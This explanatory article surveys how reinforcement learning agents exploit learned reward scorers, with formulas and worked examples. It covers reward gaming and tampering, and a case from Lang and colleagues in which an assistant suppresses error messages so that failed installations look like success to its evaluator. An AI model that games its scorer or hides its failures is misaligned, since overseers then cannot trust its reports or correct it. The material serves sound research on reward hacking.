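# How reinforcement learning agents exploit learned scorers of intention

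## What a learned scorer of intention is and what exploiting it means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour with high reward becomes more common. The reward is easy to write down for a board game but not for most things a person might want from a robot or a chatbot, so developers often train a second model to supply it. This learned scorer takes in a situation, a stretch of behaviour or a text, usually with an instruction, and returns a number that estimates how well the person's intention is fulfilled. The scorer makes mistakes, so training an agent towards high scores may lead it to behaviour that the scorer rates too highly.

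The standard example is a simulated robot hand that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal, a model learned to predict their picks, and the hand trained on that model's output rather than on a written formula for grasping. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand settled between the camera and the ball, where it only seemed to hold the ball. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that the evaluators had a single viewpoint. From there, a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around one. The researchers addressed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which let people judge depth.

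The agent can learn to hover its hand without any notion of an evaluator, so accounts that say it "tricked" its evaluators, as they tend to, claim more than the facts require. The agent starts with random movements, and some clips happen to show the hand overlapping the ball. People prefer those clips, so the scorer learns to rate such positions highly, and training moves the hand towards them. Hovering also takes less motor skill than grasping.

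### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$ (where the hand and the ball are) and the agent takes an action $a_t$ (a motor command). The policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $r_t$ follows. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

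$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes the method behind the robot hand, used 0.99 for Atari games, so a reward a hundred steps away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

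Rewards written by hand can fail. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the block over instead. Reward formulas are also slow to write. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours on one for a simulated robot's backflip, and the resulting flip was clumsier than one trained from about 900 human comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. These are good reasons to learn the reward from people's judgements, but several steps still separate a person's intention from the number the agent receives.

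### Intention, instruction, observation and score

In the robot hand example, the intention was for the hand to hold the ball. The instruction, "grasp the ball", states this only in part, because people don't think to specify that the ball should still be in the hand when seen from the side. The observation is the part of the state that the judging person or model sees, which for the evaluators was a flat image. The score is the number that results from the judgment.

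The written guide that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors shows how many choices go into turning an intention into instructions. Contractors were to judge a one-legged hopping robot first by its movement to the right, using height only to break ties. They were to rank a robot arm that stayed at a middling distance from its target above one that was near for a while and then far for a while. A different researcher might have made different choices. The guide also told contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip, which is sensible but leaves out everything the clip does not show. For example, the original versions of these simulated tasks penalised large torques in the joints, but the researchers removed the penalty because torque is invisible on video.

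Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually gets. Below, we call the intended reward the true reward. It measures whether the intention is fulfilled, and we write it as $r^*(s)$. We write the score as $\hat r(o(s), g)$, where $o(s)$ is the scorer's observation of the state and $g$ is the instruction. For a given instruction, two states that produce the same observation get the same score, however much their true rewards differ.

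### Four kinds of scorer

Most learned scorers belong to one of four types, though builders mix them freely.

| Scorer | Input | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success classifier | Image, video or state, often with the task | Attempts labelled as success or failure | Probability of success |
| Preference reward model | A clip of behaviour or a written reply | Pairs, with a person's choice between them | A number that has meaning only relative to other scores |
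| Image-text similarity | An image and a sentence | Images with their captions | Closeness of two vectors |
| Judge | Instruction, behaviour or text, and a grading prompt | Broad text and image data, sometimes graded examples | A grade or verdict, often with reasons |

A success classifier seems the most direct of these, since it estimates what the person cares about, but it depends heavily on which failures its builders collected. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), which trains a related kind of model to compare robot attempts by progress, found that fine-tuning on successful attempts alone lowered accuracy by 26% on pairs of one success and one failure.

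Preference reward models need no definition of success at all. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, each one to two seconds long. Their model assigns a number $\hat r$ to every observation $o$ and action $a$, adds these up over each clip, and converts the two sums into a probability that the person prefers the first:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

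This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which is related to the Elo ratings in chess. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. It counts a tie as half a vote each way and excludes pairs that the person could not compare.

The predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. When the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so no particular score means the task is done. A high score means that people would probably prefer this clip to most others, but the ball may still not be in the hand. When the method is applied to language models, the scorer usually gives a single score to a whole reply instead of summing scores over a clip.

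Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. This helps with occasional slips but not with errors that every evaluator makes in the same direction, such as the one the robot hand caused.

Image-text similarity uses one network to turn an image into a vector and another to turn a sentence into a vector. Training on captioned images moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This method is appealing because a new task needs only a new sentence. But an image can score high because it contains the right things, even if they are in the wrong arrangement.

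*IntentScore* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from similarity and adds labels for correctness. It rates the actions of computer-use agents, which are language models that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. One encoder takes the screenshot, the user's instruction and the recent steps. The other takes a candidate action and the agent's reason for proposing it, such as pressing Enter to save. The score is a scaled cosine between the vectors the two encoders produce. The name is a little misleading here because "intent" refers to the agent's stated reason, and the user's intention comes in only through the instruction.

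The training data were 398,828 recorded steps from Windows, Mac and Ubuntu machines, each labelled as correct or incorrect. Chen and colleagues report that similarity training alone gave correct and incorrect actions almost the same score, but their ablation suggests the problem was milder. With similarity training alone, the model ranked the correct action above one from a neighbouring step in 86.6% of test pairs, and adding a loss that lowers the scores of wrong actions raised this to 87.9%. Including the agent's reason made a bigger difference, raising accuracy from 90.2% to 94.9% on a larger version of the model.

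IntentScore has so far been used to choose among actions that an existing agent proposes. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks, this raised the success rate by 6.9 percentage points to 52.1%. Chen and colleagues did not train an agent on the score. If an agent were trained on it, the agent would write part of the scorer's input, and training could then favour convincing reasons for wrong clicks.

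Judges are the easiest scorers to set up, because a general model with a prompt can grade almost anything. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared its own specially trained video model with general-purpose ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Each model estimated a robot's progress from video, and its estimates served as the training reward.

### False positives and scorer exploitation

A false positive is a state or trajectory that the scorer rates highly although it does not fulfil the intention. A natural way to judge whether a score is high is to compare it with the scores of real successes. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a clear case in Robometer, a visual scorer for robots. Across 20,992 recorded attempts, successes scored 0.651 on average, while attempts that failed because the robot dealt with the wrong object scored 0.701. Other failures averaged 0.137. A randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly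 chosen wrong-object failure only about 37% of the time.

An overall accuracy figure hides this reversed ranking. Across all failures together, Robometer ranks a success above a failure 81% of the time. The reversal was present before any training on Robometer, since the starting policy's 512 attempts included 72 wrong-object failures and Robometer ranked successes below those too.

Having false positives is thus a property of the scorer together with the range of behaviour one tests it on. Scorer exploitation is something that happens in training: the false positives become more frequent. With $F$ for the set of trajectories that are false positives, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the policy before training on the score and $\pi$ for the policy afterwards, exploitation means

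$$P_{\pi}(\tau \in F) > P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\tau \in F).$$

(Stricter definitions compare expected true reward, and ask whether a given score leaves room for any such loss.)

Exploitation has to be measured against the starting policy, because a model that produces as many well-scored wrong answers after training as before has a problem that training failed to fix, not one that training caused. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests for this difference by training one fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning and tracking both the reward and an independent check of correctness. Training selected for errors in at least some settings, where the answers whose reward had gone up failed the check more often than the full set of answers did.

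An agent that gets low scores is not exploiting the scorer, however badly it performs. *SOLE-R1* uses this test to classify failed training runs. It calls a failure reward hacking when the scorer scored the task as a success but the robot had not succeeded, and this was the main way the general-purpose judges failed. When training with the paper's own model failed, the scores were more often low too. The model correctly scored the task as unfinished, but its rewards were too flat or too noisy to learn from.

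An agent can exploit a learned scorer even if no person was ever fooled. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start of training. The labels came from the game's real score, so no evaluator had misjudged a clip. On Pong, some agents still learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up endless identical volleys, because the scorer had learned only part of what mattered.

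Strangeness is also a poor guide. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped win the game. Krakovna and colleagues put unexpected solutions on a spectrum from this move to the flipped Lego block, and concede that there is no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones. Go has a winner, but with a learned scorer somebody has to ask whether the result is what the person intended and would accept, and the person may not have a ready answer.

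### Gaming the scorer and tampering with it

Writers also use "reward hacking" more broadly than this. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides it into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits an error in the reward function that gives high reward to undesired behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, including the feedback that trains the scorer, the observation the scorer receives, its code and the memory that holds the result. For instance, a bug in *Super Mario World* lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.

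The distinction matters because a more accurate scorer would, at least in principle, solve gaming but would not stop an agent that can overwrite the scorer's output. Preventing that requires securing the software, the hardware and the feedback. Here, scorer exploitation means gaming, in which the scorer runs as built but the agent reaches inputs that the scorer gets wrong.

The line between gaming and tampering is not perfectly sharp, and the robot hand is a borderline case. Because the hand blocked the view, it could be said to have interfered with the observation, which Leike and colleagues list as a way to tamper. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens to collect the reward for diamonds. Their introduction separates tampering from gaming, but they later class tampering with the scorer's input as a kind of gaming.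 It seems more useful to treat the hand as gaming too, since it didn't change the camera or the scorer, and giving better information to the people whose judgements trained the scorer fixed the problem.

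## Why a scorer rates the wrong states highly

Better depth cues fixed the robot hand's behaviour because its evaluators had been unable to see how far the hand was from the ball. Other false positives occur in states that nobody labelled, or because the scorer measures how closely a state resembles the instruction instead of whether the task succeeded, or because people see everything and still judge wrongly. These causes often occur together, but collecting more labels helps with some more than others, so this section covers them separately.

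### States without labels

Labels take people's time, so they cover only a small part of the situations an agent can reach, but the scorer returns a number for all of them. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, use the term "reward delusion" for the errors that appear when an agent strays far from the labelled data. They illustrate it with a graph of reward against the states of the task. The scorer's curve stays close to the true reward around the labelled states, but is far above it in a wide region without labels.

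A simple case shows how this comes about. Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster, and $x$ is the distance in centimetres that it has pushed the mug. The coaster starts at about 5 cm and ends at about 12 cm. Someone labels attempts with $x$ between 0 and 10 as successes or failures, and a classifier fitted to these labels comes out as

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.8(x-5)}}$$

The score is 0.04 at $x=1$ and 0.5 at $x=5$, where the mug is half on the coaster and the labels are mixed. A real success at $x=9$ scores 0.96. At $x=30$ the mug has gone over the edge of the table, but the score is above 0.999.

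This classifier fits its training data well. Between 0 and 10 cm, pushing further never made the outcome worse, and a curve of this form can only keep rising. A curve that came down again after 12 cm would have fitted the same labels just as well. Even the small gap between 0.96 and 0.999 is enough to mislead an agent that maximises the score, because the worse state has the higher score. Before the formula converts them to probabilities, the two values are 3.2 and 20, so a developer who used the raw values as reward would give about six times as much reward for the broken mug.

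When a scorer takes camera images rather than a single distance as input, nobody can plot its curve and look for where it goes wrong. The labels in Xu and Denil's experiments were nearly ideal. They came from the simulator's true reward and covered policies at every stage from random movement to expert performance, with 50 trajectories each for walking and for lifting an object, and 200 for stacking blocks. An ordinary reward model fitted to these labels still greatly overestimated the reward once a lifting policy had trained on it.

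*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same weakness in success classifiers for real robots. A policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the classifier may call them successes. Singh and colleagues think that only a training set with failures from the entire state space would rule this out. Some failures are easy to collect, but collecting every kind is very hard. A mug can miss its coaster by being on the floor, upside down, behind the robot's arm or in pieces, and whoever assembles the training set must anticipate each of these or wait for the robot to produce it.

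More labels do help with this cause if they cover the right states. A few labelled examples of mugs on the floor, and a model flexible enough to bend its curve back down, would remove the error at 30 cm. But it is hard to know which states to label, since a single training run can pass through tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

### Similarity in place of fulfilment

Similarity scorers have a further problem, because what they measure is not success in the first place. With $E(\tau)$ for the vector of the agent's trajectory and $E(g)$ for that of the instruction, their score is the cosine

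$$\hat r(\tau, g) = \frac{E(\tau) \cdot E(g)}{\lVert E(\tau) \rVert \, \lVert E(g) \rVert}$$

This works as a reward only to the extent that the two encoders place finished tasks closer to the instruction than unfinished or botched ones. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) identify two ways the encoders fail to do this.

State entanglement means that the score follows shared words and appearances instead of the change in the world that the instruction asks for. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ in one word, so their vectors may lie close together, but the two actions lead to very different states. Composition insensitivity means that the score does not properly reflect how the parts of a task fit together. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score for only picking up the tool. An agent told to turn off the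 machinery and then perform maintenance may get a high score for doing the maintenance first, which is dangerous.

A toy encoder that only counts contents reproduces both faults. If one coordinate stands for the tool and another for the repair, the instruction to do both is $(1,1)$. Picking up the tool and stopping gives $(1,0)$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the instruction. Doing both in the wrong order gives $(1,1)$ and a perfect score of 1, because the vector does not record order. In the pill example, the coordinates count "take", "pill", "red" and "blue". Taking the blue pill scores 0.67 against the instruction to take the red one, whereas an unrelated action scores 0. Real encoders are much richer than this, so the toy does not show how much of this behaviour they retain.

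Huang and colleagues tested this in three games: *Montezuma's Revenge*, a hard Atari adventure; Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of *Minecraft*; and Minigrid, where the agent has to touch objects in a set order. They took matching pairs of trajectory and instruction and spoiled them in several ways:

- They played the trajectory's frames backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for example by turning "do" into "do not do" or "avoid".
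- They joined two pairs into a longer one and swapped the order of the trajectories or of the instructions, but not both.
- They joined two pairs and cut off the second trajectory or the second instruction.

The models still gave the spoiled pairs high similarity scores. Most of these pairs are clear failures, but one kind is debatable. If the agent carries out two instructions and the scorer is given only the first, a high score seems defensible because the agent has followed that instruction and then done something more. The pair with the second trajectory missing is the better test, since half the task is undone.

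False positives remained even after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on expert play from these games and included similarly spoiled pairs as examples of what to score low. They used 80,000 training pairs for Crafter and Minigrid, though only about 300 for *Montezuma's Revenge*. More labels of the right kind therefore did not fully solve the problem. Gaps in training coverage probably still play a part, because the games' abstract graphics differ greatly from the photographs that such encoders mostly learn from, and Minigrid's plain shapes gave the models particular trouble.

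Another partial remedy is to give the agent one instruction at a time, so that the program, rather than the scorer, keeps the order. The scorers in these experiments already worked this way. The order can still go wrong within an instruction, because one sentence often contains several steps.

These findings concern compact encoders that reduce a trajectory and a sentence to one vector each. Huang and colleagues contrast them with language models, some of which handle word order better. A judge that reads the instruction and reasons about a video does not have to reduce the match to the angle between two vectors, so its errors may be quite different.

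### What the evaluators cannot see

More labels would not have helped with the robot hand, since people looking from the same camera angle would have made the same mistake. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens in general when people judge behaviour they only partly see. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an agent on a scorer fitted to people's comparisons. In their model, the agent has access to the full state, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file.

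Let $G^*(\tau)$ be the return of a trajectory under the true reward, and let $o(\tau)$ be what the evaluator sees of it. Several trajectories may look the same, so the evaluator has a belief $B(\tau' \mid o)$, the probability that trajectory $\tau'$ lies behind observation $o$. The evaluator values an observation at the average return of the trajectories that might have produced it:

$$\hat G(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau)) \, G^*(\tau')$$

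Comparisons between trajectories depend on these values through the same Bradley-Terry formula as before. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns exactly $\hat G$, up to a constant. Training on this scorer favours the policy with the highest average $\hat G$, $\hat J(\pi)$, but the person wants the policy with the highest average true return, $J^*(\pi)$.

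The evaluator can err in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each trajectory:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\ \hat G(\tau) - G^*(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\ G^*(\tau) - \hat G(\tau))$$

A bar over $E^+$ or $E^-$ means its average under a policy. A policy can misbehave in two ways relative to another policy. In **deceptive inflation**, it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $\hat J$, so it looks better and people overrate it more. In **overjustification**, it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J^*$, so people underrate it less, but it gets less done. "Deceptive" here describes only the effect on the evaluator's beliefs.

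The main theorem compares the best policy by the learned scorer, $\hat\pi$, with the truly best policy, $\pi^*$. If observations are deterministic and each policy falls short of the best by the other's standard, $\hat\pi$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

$$\hat J(\pi) = J^*(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$ raises $\hat J$ and lowers $J^*$, so $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must rise. This means either $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls. A rise in $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $\hat J$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J^*$ is overjustification.

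Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads only the log, and the assistant can add code to its command to suppress error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA successfully earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. Once the drivers are installed, the total is therefore 11 if CUDA installs successfully, −4 if it fails visibly, −5 if the failure is hidden, and 1 if the assistant stops without trying.

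A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log considers the two equally likely, and so values it at $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times 1 = -2$. Suppose also that the installation succeeds half the time. The three policies then compare as follows.

| After installing the drivers | True value $J^*$ | Value by the scorer $\hat J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
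| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The scorer gives the highest score to the policy that hides errors, and would do so until the evaluator thought a silent log was at least 83% likely to conceal a failure. A hidden failure scores −2, far below the 11 of a success, but it still scores better than a visible failure, and that is enough to change which policy ranks first.

A second example from Lang and colleagues contains a false positive in the full sense. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and can choose whether to add NumPy, a library for it. The installation command prints nothing when it succeeds, so doing nothing leaves the same log as a success. Relative to having Python alone, adding NumPy is worth 5 and a failed attempt is worth −1. If the evaluator believes that an empty log means success 90% of the time, a real success and doing nothing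 both score 4.5. An attempt that succeeds half the time and otherwise prints an error averages 1.75, so doing nothing scores higher than trying.

A more suspicious evaluator avoids this but can cause overjustification. This happens in the CUDA example if the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is the best choice, with a true value of 1, but it looks like hiding a failure, so the scorer values it at −4.4. Trying the installation with errors displayed has a true value of −2.5, and the scorer values it the same. The scorer therefore rates an attempt that will probably fail above stopping, mainly because the evaluator can see the failure.

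Lang and colleagues checked their thresholds by training on a simulated evaluator, and the learned policy switched where the theory predicted in every CUDA case and all but four of the NumPy cases. This confirms the mathematics more than it shows how people behave. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, and it depends on evaluators not knowing what kind of policy they are judging. An evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would get the policy's average value right without looking at the log.

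Telling the training algorithm what the evaluator could see repairs the scorer in some cases, but in others the feedback lacks the necessary information. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log with or without the code that suppresses errors, so the evaluator's comparisons determine only the average value of those two outcomes. A scorer can fit the feedback perfectly and still encourage hiding errors if it assigns a very high value to success with suppressed errors and offsets it with a low value for ordinary success.

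Even when its labels are right, a learned scorer can receive less information than the agent. In Xu and Denil's robot tasks, the scorer received camera images, while the policy received the positions of things directly. The scorer gave high values after a robot had dropped its object because the gripper was outside the picture. Xu and Denil correctly treat this as a state unlike the labelled ones, but labelling more such images would have solved only part of the problem. If some of those images came from robots still holding the object, even the most accurate scorer possible would give them all the same middling value.

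### Mistakes that the raters share

People also misjudge what they can see, because they get tired, skim long answers and mistake confidence for knowledge. The scorer learns from their recorded choices, so whether it learns these mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern.

The random slips that Christiano and colleagues allowed for do little harm, because raters still choose the better option more often than not. But suppose raters share a mistake and all act as if the value of a reply were $r^* + b$, where $b$ is a bonus for something that should not count. A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons then learns $r^* + b$, because that sum best predicts their choices.

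Suppose a correct reply in hesitant wording is worth 2 and a wrong reply in confident wording is worth 0. If raters add 3 for confident wording, the wrong reply leads by 1 and they choose it 73% of the time. The scorer learns to rate it higher by the same margin. Checking the scorer against fresh labels from the same raters will not reveal the problem, because the raters will still favor confident wording. A scorer that ranked the two replies correctly would agree with those labels less often.

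If anything, collecting more labels makes this worse. Many projects ask several people and take the majority, which helps remove random slips. But if five raters each independently have a 73% chance of choosing the wrong reply, the majority chooses it about 88% of the time, the same rate at which it would be right if each rater had a 73% chance of being right.

Lang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work suggesting that it would be hard for a training algorithm to learn how people err and correct for it. A wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they value, and an algorithm cannot learn both people's values and their pattern of mistakes from their choices without further assumptions. In the example above, someone who is misled by a confident tone and someone who really prefers one make identical choices. Telling them apart takes outside information,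 such as a check of whether the reply is correct.

Lang and colleagues leave such mistakes out of their model. They assume that the evaluator reasons consistently from what is in the log. They call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The two causes are also hard to separate when time is short. A rater who reads only fifty lines of a thousand-line log has, in effect, a partial observation, even if the whole log was available.

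### Why average accuracy says little about states found by search

Developers usually check a scorer on a test set that resembles its training data. For the mug, the test set would be more attempts between 0 and 10 cm, and the classifier would do well on them. That result would be correct for those attempts, but it wouldn't show how the classifier rates the mug on the floor.

Even on familiar states, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a scorer accepts 97% of successes and only 1% of failures. On a test set that is half successes, about 99% of the attempts it accepts are real successes. But if a new agent succeeds once in a hundred tries, failures outnumber successes 99 to 1. Only about 49% of the attempts the same scorer accepts are then real successes, even before the agent has learned anything from it.

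Search makes the gap much wider because it favours states that the scorer overrates. A state's score is its true reward plus an error, so the states with the highest scores tend to have large positive errors. The errors can therefore average zero over the test set and still be strongly positive in the states that the search returns.

An agent can exploit a scorer even if the scorer's errors are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 typical states is a failure that outscores every real success. A test set of 5,000 typical states has a 61% chance of containing no such failure, and containing one lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of 50,000 states has a 99% chance of finding at least one and therefore keeping a failure. A learning agent does not sample states independently, but it returns to states that scored well, so it needs to find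 such a failure only a few times.

Huang and colleagues ran into this gap with one of their Crafter scorers. On held-out pairs its precision was 0.98, meaning that only 2% of the pairs it accepted were wrong, and yet agents trained on such scorers could do poorly. They blame false positives in states outside the test distribution. This is plausible, but Crafter is not the cleanest evidence for it, because they also found that the fixed list of instructions held agents back in that game. (The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.85 for this scorer, although its precision and recall would imply 0.98. The exact figures may therefore not be reliable.)

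Singh and colleagues had to decide which of a robot's states to show a person for labelling. Asking about the states that the classifier rated most likely to be successes worked best, because a policy that seeks high scores will go to those states, and any false positives it can exploit are among them. A standard alternative is to ask about the states where the classifier is least certain, which is sensible for someone who wants it to be accurate everywhere, but this did not work very well.

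## How the score enters the reward

How much reward an agent gets from a false positive depends on how the developer uses the score. The score can be the whole reward, a test that ends the episode, or a bonus added to a reward from another source. It can also serve as a potential, so that the agent gains reward when the score rises and loses reward when it falls. The same overrated state may earn the agent ten points under one arrangement and nothing under another.

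Suppose a robot can finish its task on its third step. It can also move aside on its first step, into a state that brings the task no closer but scores 1, the same as a real success. It can stay there indefinitely. All other unfinished states score 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 on the third step is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the start.

### The score as the whole reward

Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots this way, with no other reward. If our robot receives the score at every step, staying in the false-positive state is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Finishing the task is worth 0.81 if the episode ends there. If the robot can stay at the goal and keep collecting the score, finishing is worth 8.1, which is still less than 10 because the goal is farther away.

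A language model usually gets one score for a complete reply, so it can't earn reward from the same false positive more than once per reply. A wrong reply therefore has to score higher than the right ones, or at least be easier to find, for the model to learn it.

A preference reward model has a less obvious problem, which is that the constant left undetermined by people's comparisons may change what the agent learns. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that shifting all rewards is harmless only if every trajectory from a given state has the same length. Suppose the example has no false positive, so that only the goal scores 1 and reaching it ends the episode. Finishing is then worth 0.81 and wandering forever is worth 0. Adding 0.2 to every score leaves the scorer's ranking of states unchanged, but it raises the value of finishing to 1.35 and the value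 of wandering forever to 2, so the best policy never finishes.

### The score as a test that ends the episode

A developer can instead end the episode once the score passes a threshold and give a fixed reward of 1. The agent then can't accumulate reward by staying in a state that the scorer wrongly rates as a success, and it gains nothing from pushing the score far above the threshold. The training recipe for Robometer includes a test of this kind.

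The agent can still exploit any state that passes the test. In the example, the false positive yields 1 on the first step and the goal yields 0.81 after discounting, so the robot learns to end the episode early without doing the task. Discounting favours whichever accepted state is quickest to reach, and failed attempts are often quicker than successful ones.

Checking every frame also gives the agent many chances to pass by mistake. If a test wrongly accepts 1% of frames, and the errors are independent, an attempt of 200 frames has an 87% chance of passing at least once. Requiring several accepted frames in a row filters out these isolated errors, but not a state that the scorer reliably overrates.

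Giving the agent the score as a reward at every step can also cause the opposite fault. Suppose the episode ends when the score reaches 0.9. Staying at 0.89 forever yields a total discounted reward of 8.9, while crossing the threshold yields 0.9 once, so the agent learns to stay just below the threshold.

### The score as a bonus

A reliable task reward often exists but comes too rarely for an agent to learn from. For example, a simulator may give a reward of 1 when a drawer is open and 0 otherwise, and an agent that starts with random movements may never open it. Reward shaping adds rewards to guide such an agent. The obvious way to do this with a scorer is to add a fraction of the score to the reward at each step.

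If the developer adds half the score to the reward, the goal's task reward is still worth 0.81, but the robot now receives 0.5 per step in the false-positive state. Staying there is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$, so the robot stays. Even two steps there are worth 0.95, more than the task reward. The score also adds a bonus at the goal, but this raises the value of finishing only to 1.22.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two early cases with hand-written bonuses. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards its goal rode in small circles, collecting reward each time it approached the goal and losing none when it turned away.

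In the example, shrinking the bonus below 0.081 per step would make the goal the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the limit drops to about 0.0098, because the agent gives more weight to later rewards. Choosing a safe value requires knowing in advance how far away the goal is and how long the agent can stay in a false positive. As Forbes and colleagues note, shrinking the bonus also makes it less useful as guidance, and in general it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

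### The score as a potential

The bicycle's reward had no charge for riding away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this kind of balance, and gave a form that has it. Choose any bounded function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called the potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add

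$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the task reward. The score can be the potential, errors included, because for a fixed instruction it depends only on the state that the scorer observes.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

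Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If the task has no fixed end and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent cannot influence because it does not choose its starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

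The same holds for the choice of a single action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. With shaping, it becomes

$$\tilde Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the best action does not change.

In the example, the potential $\Phi$ is now half the score, so it is 0.5 in the false-positive state and 0 at the start. Entering the false-positive state yields $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$. Each further step there yields $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.05$.

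| Step in the false-positive state | Bonus, discounted | Potential-based reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Second | 0.450 | −0.045 |
| Third | 0.405 | −0.041 |
| All later steps | 3.645 | −0.365 |
| Total | 5 | 0 |

The small penalties add up to exactly what the robot gained on entering, so the potential adds a total of $-\Phi(s_0) = 0$ to its return. The potential also adds 0 for the robot that goes to the goal and ends the episode, provided the goal's potential is set to zero. Finishing therefore yields a return of 0.81, and the false positive yields 0. If the start had scored high enough to have a potential of 0.2, both returns would be 0.2 lower and finishing would still yield more.

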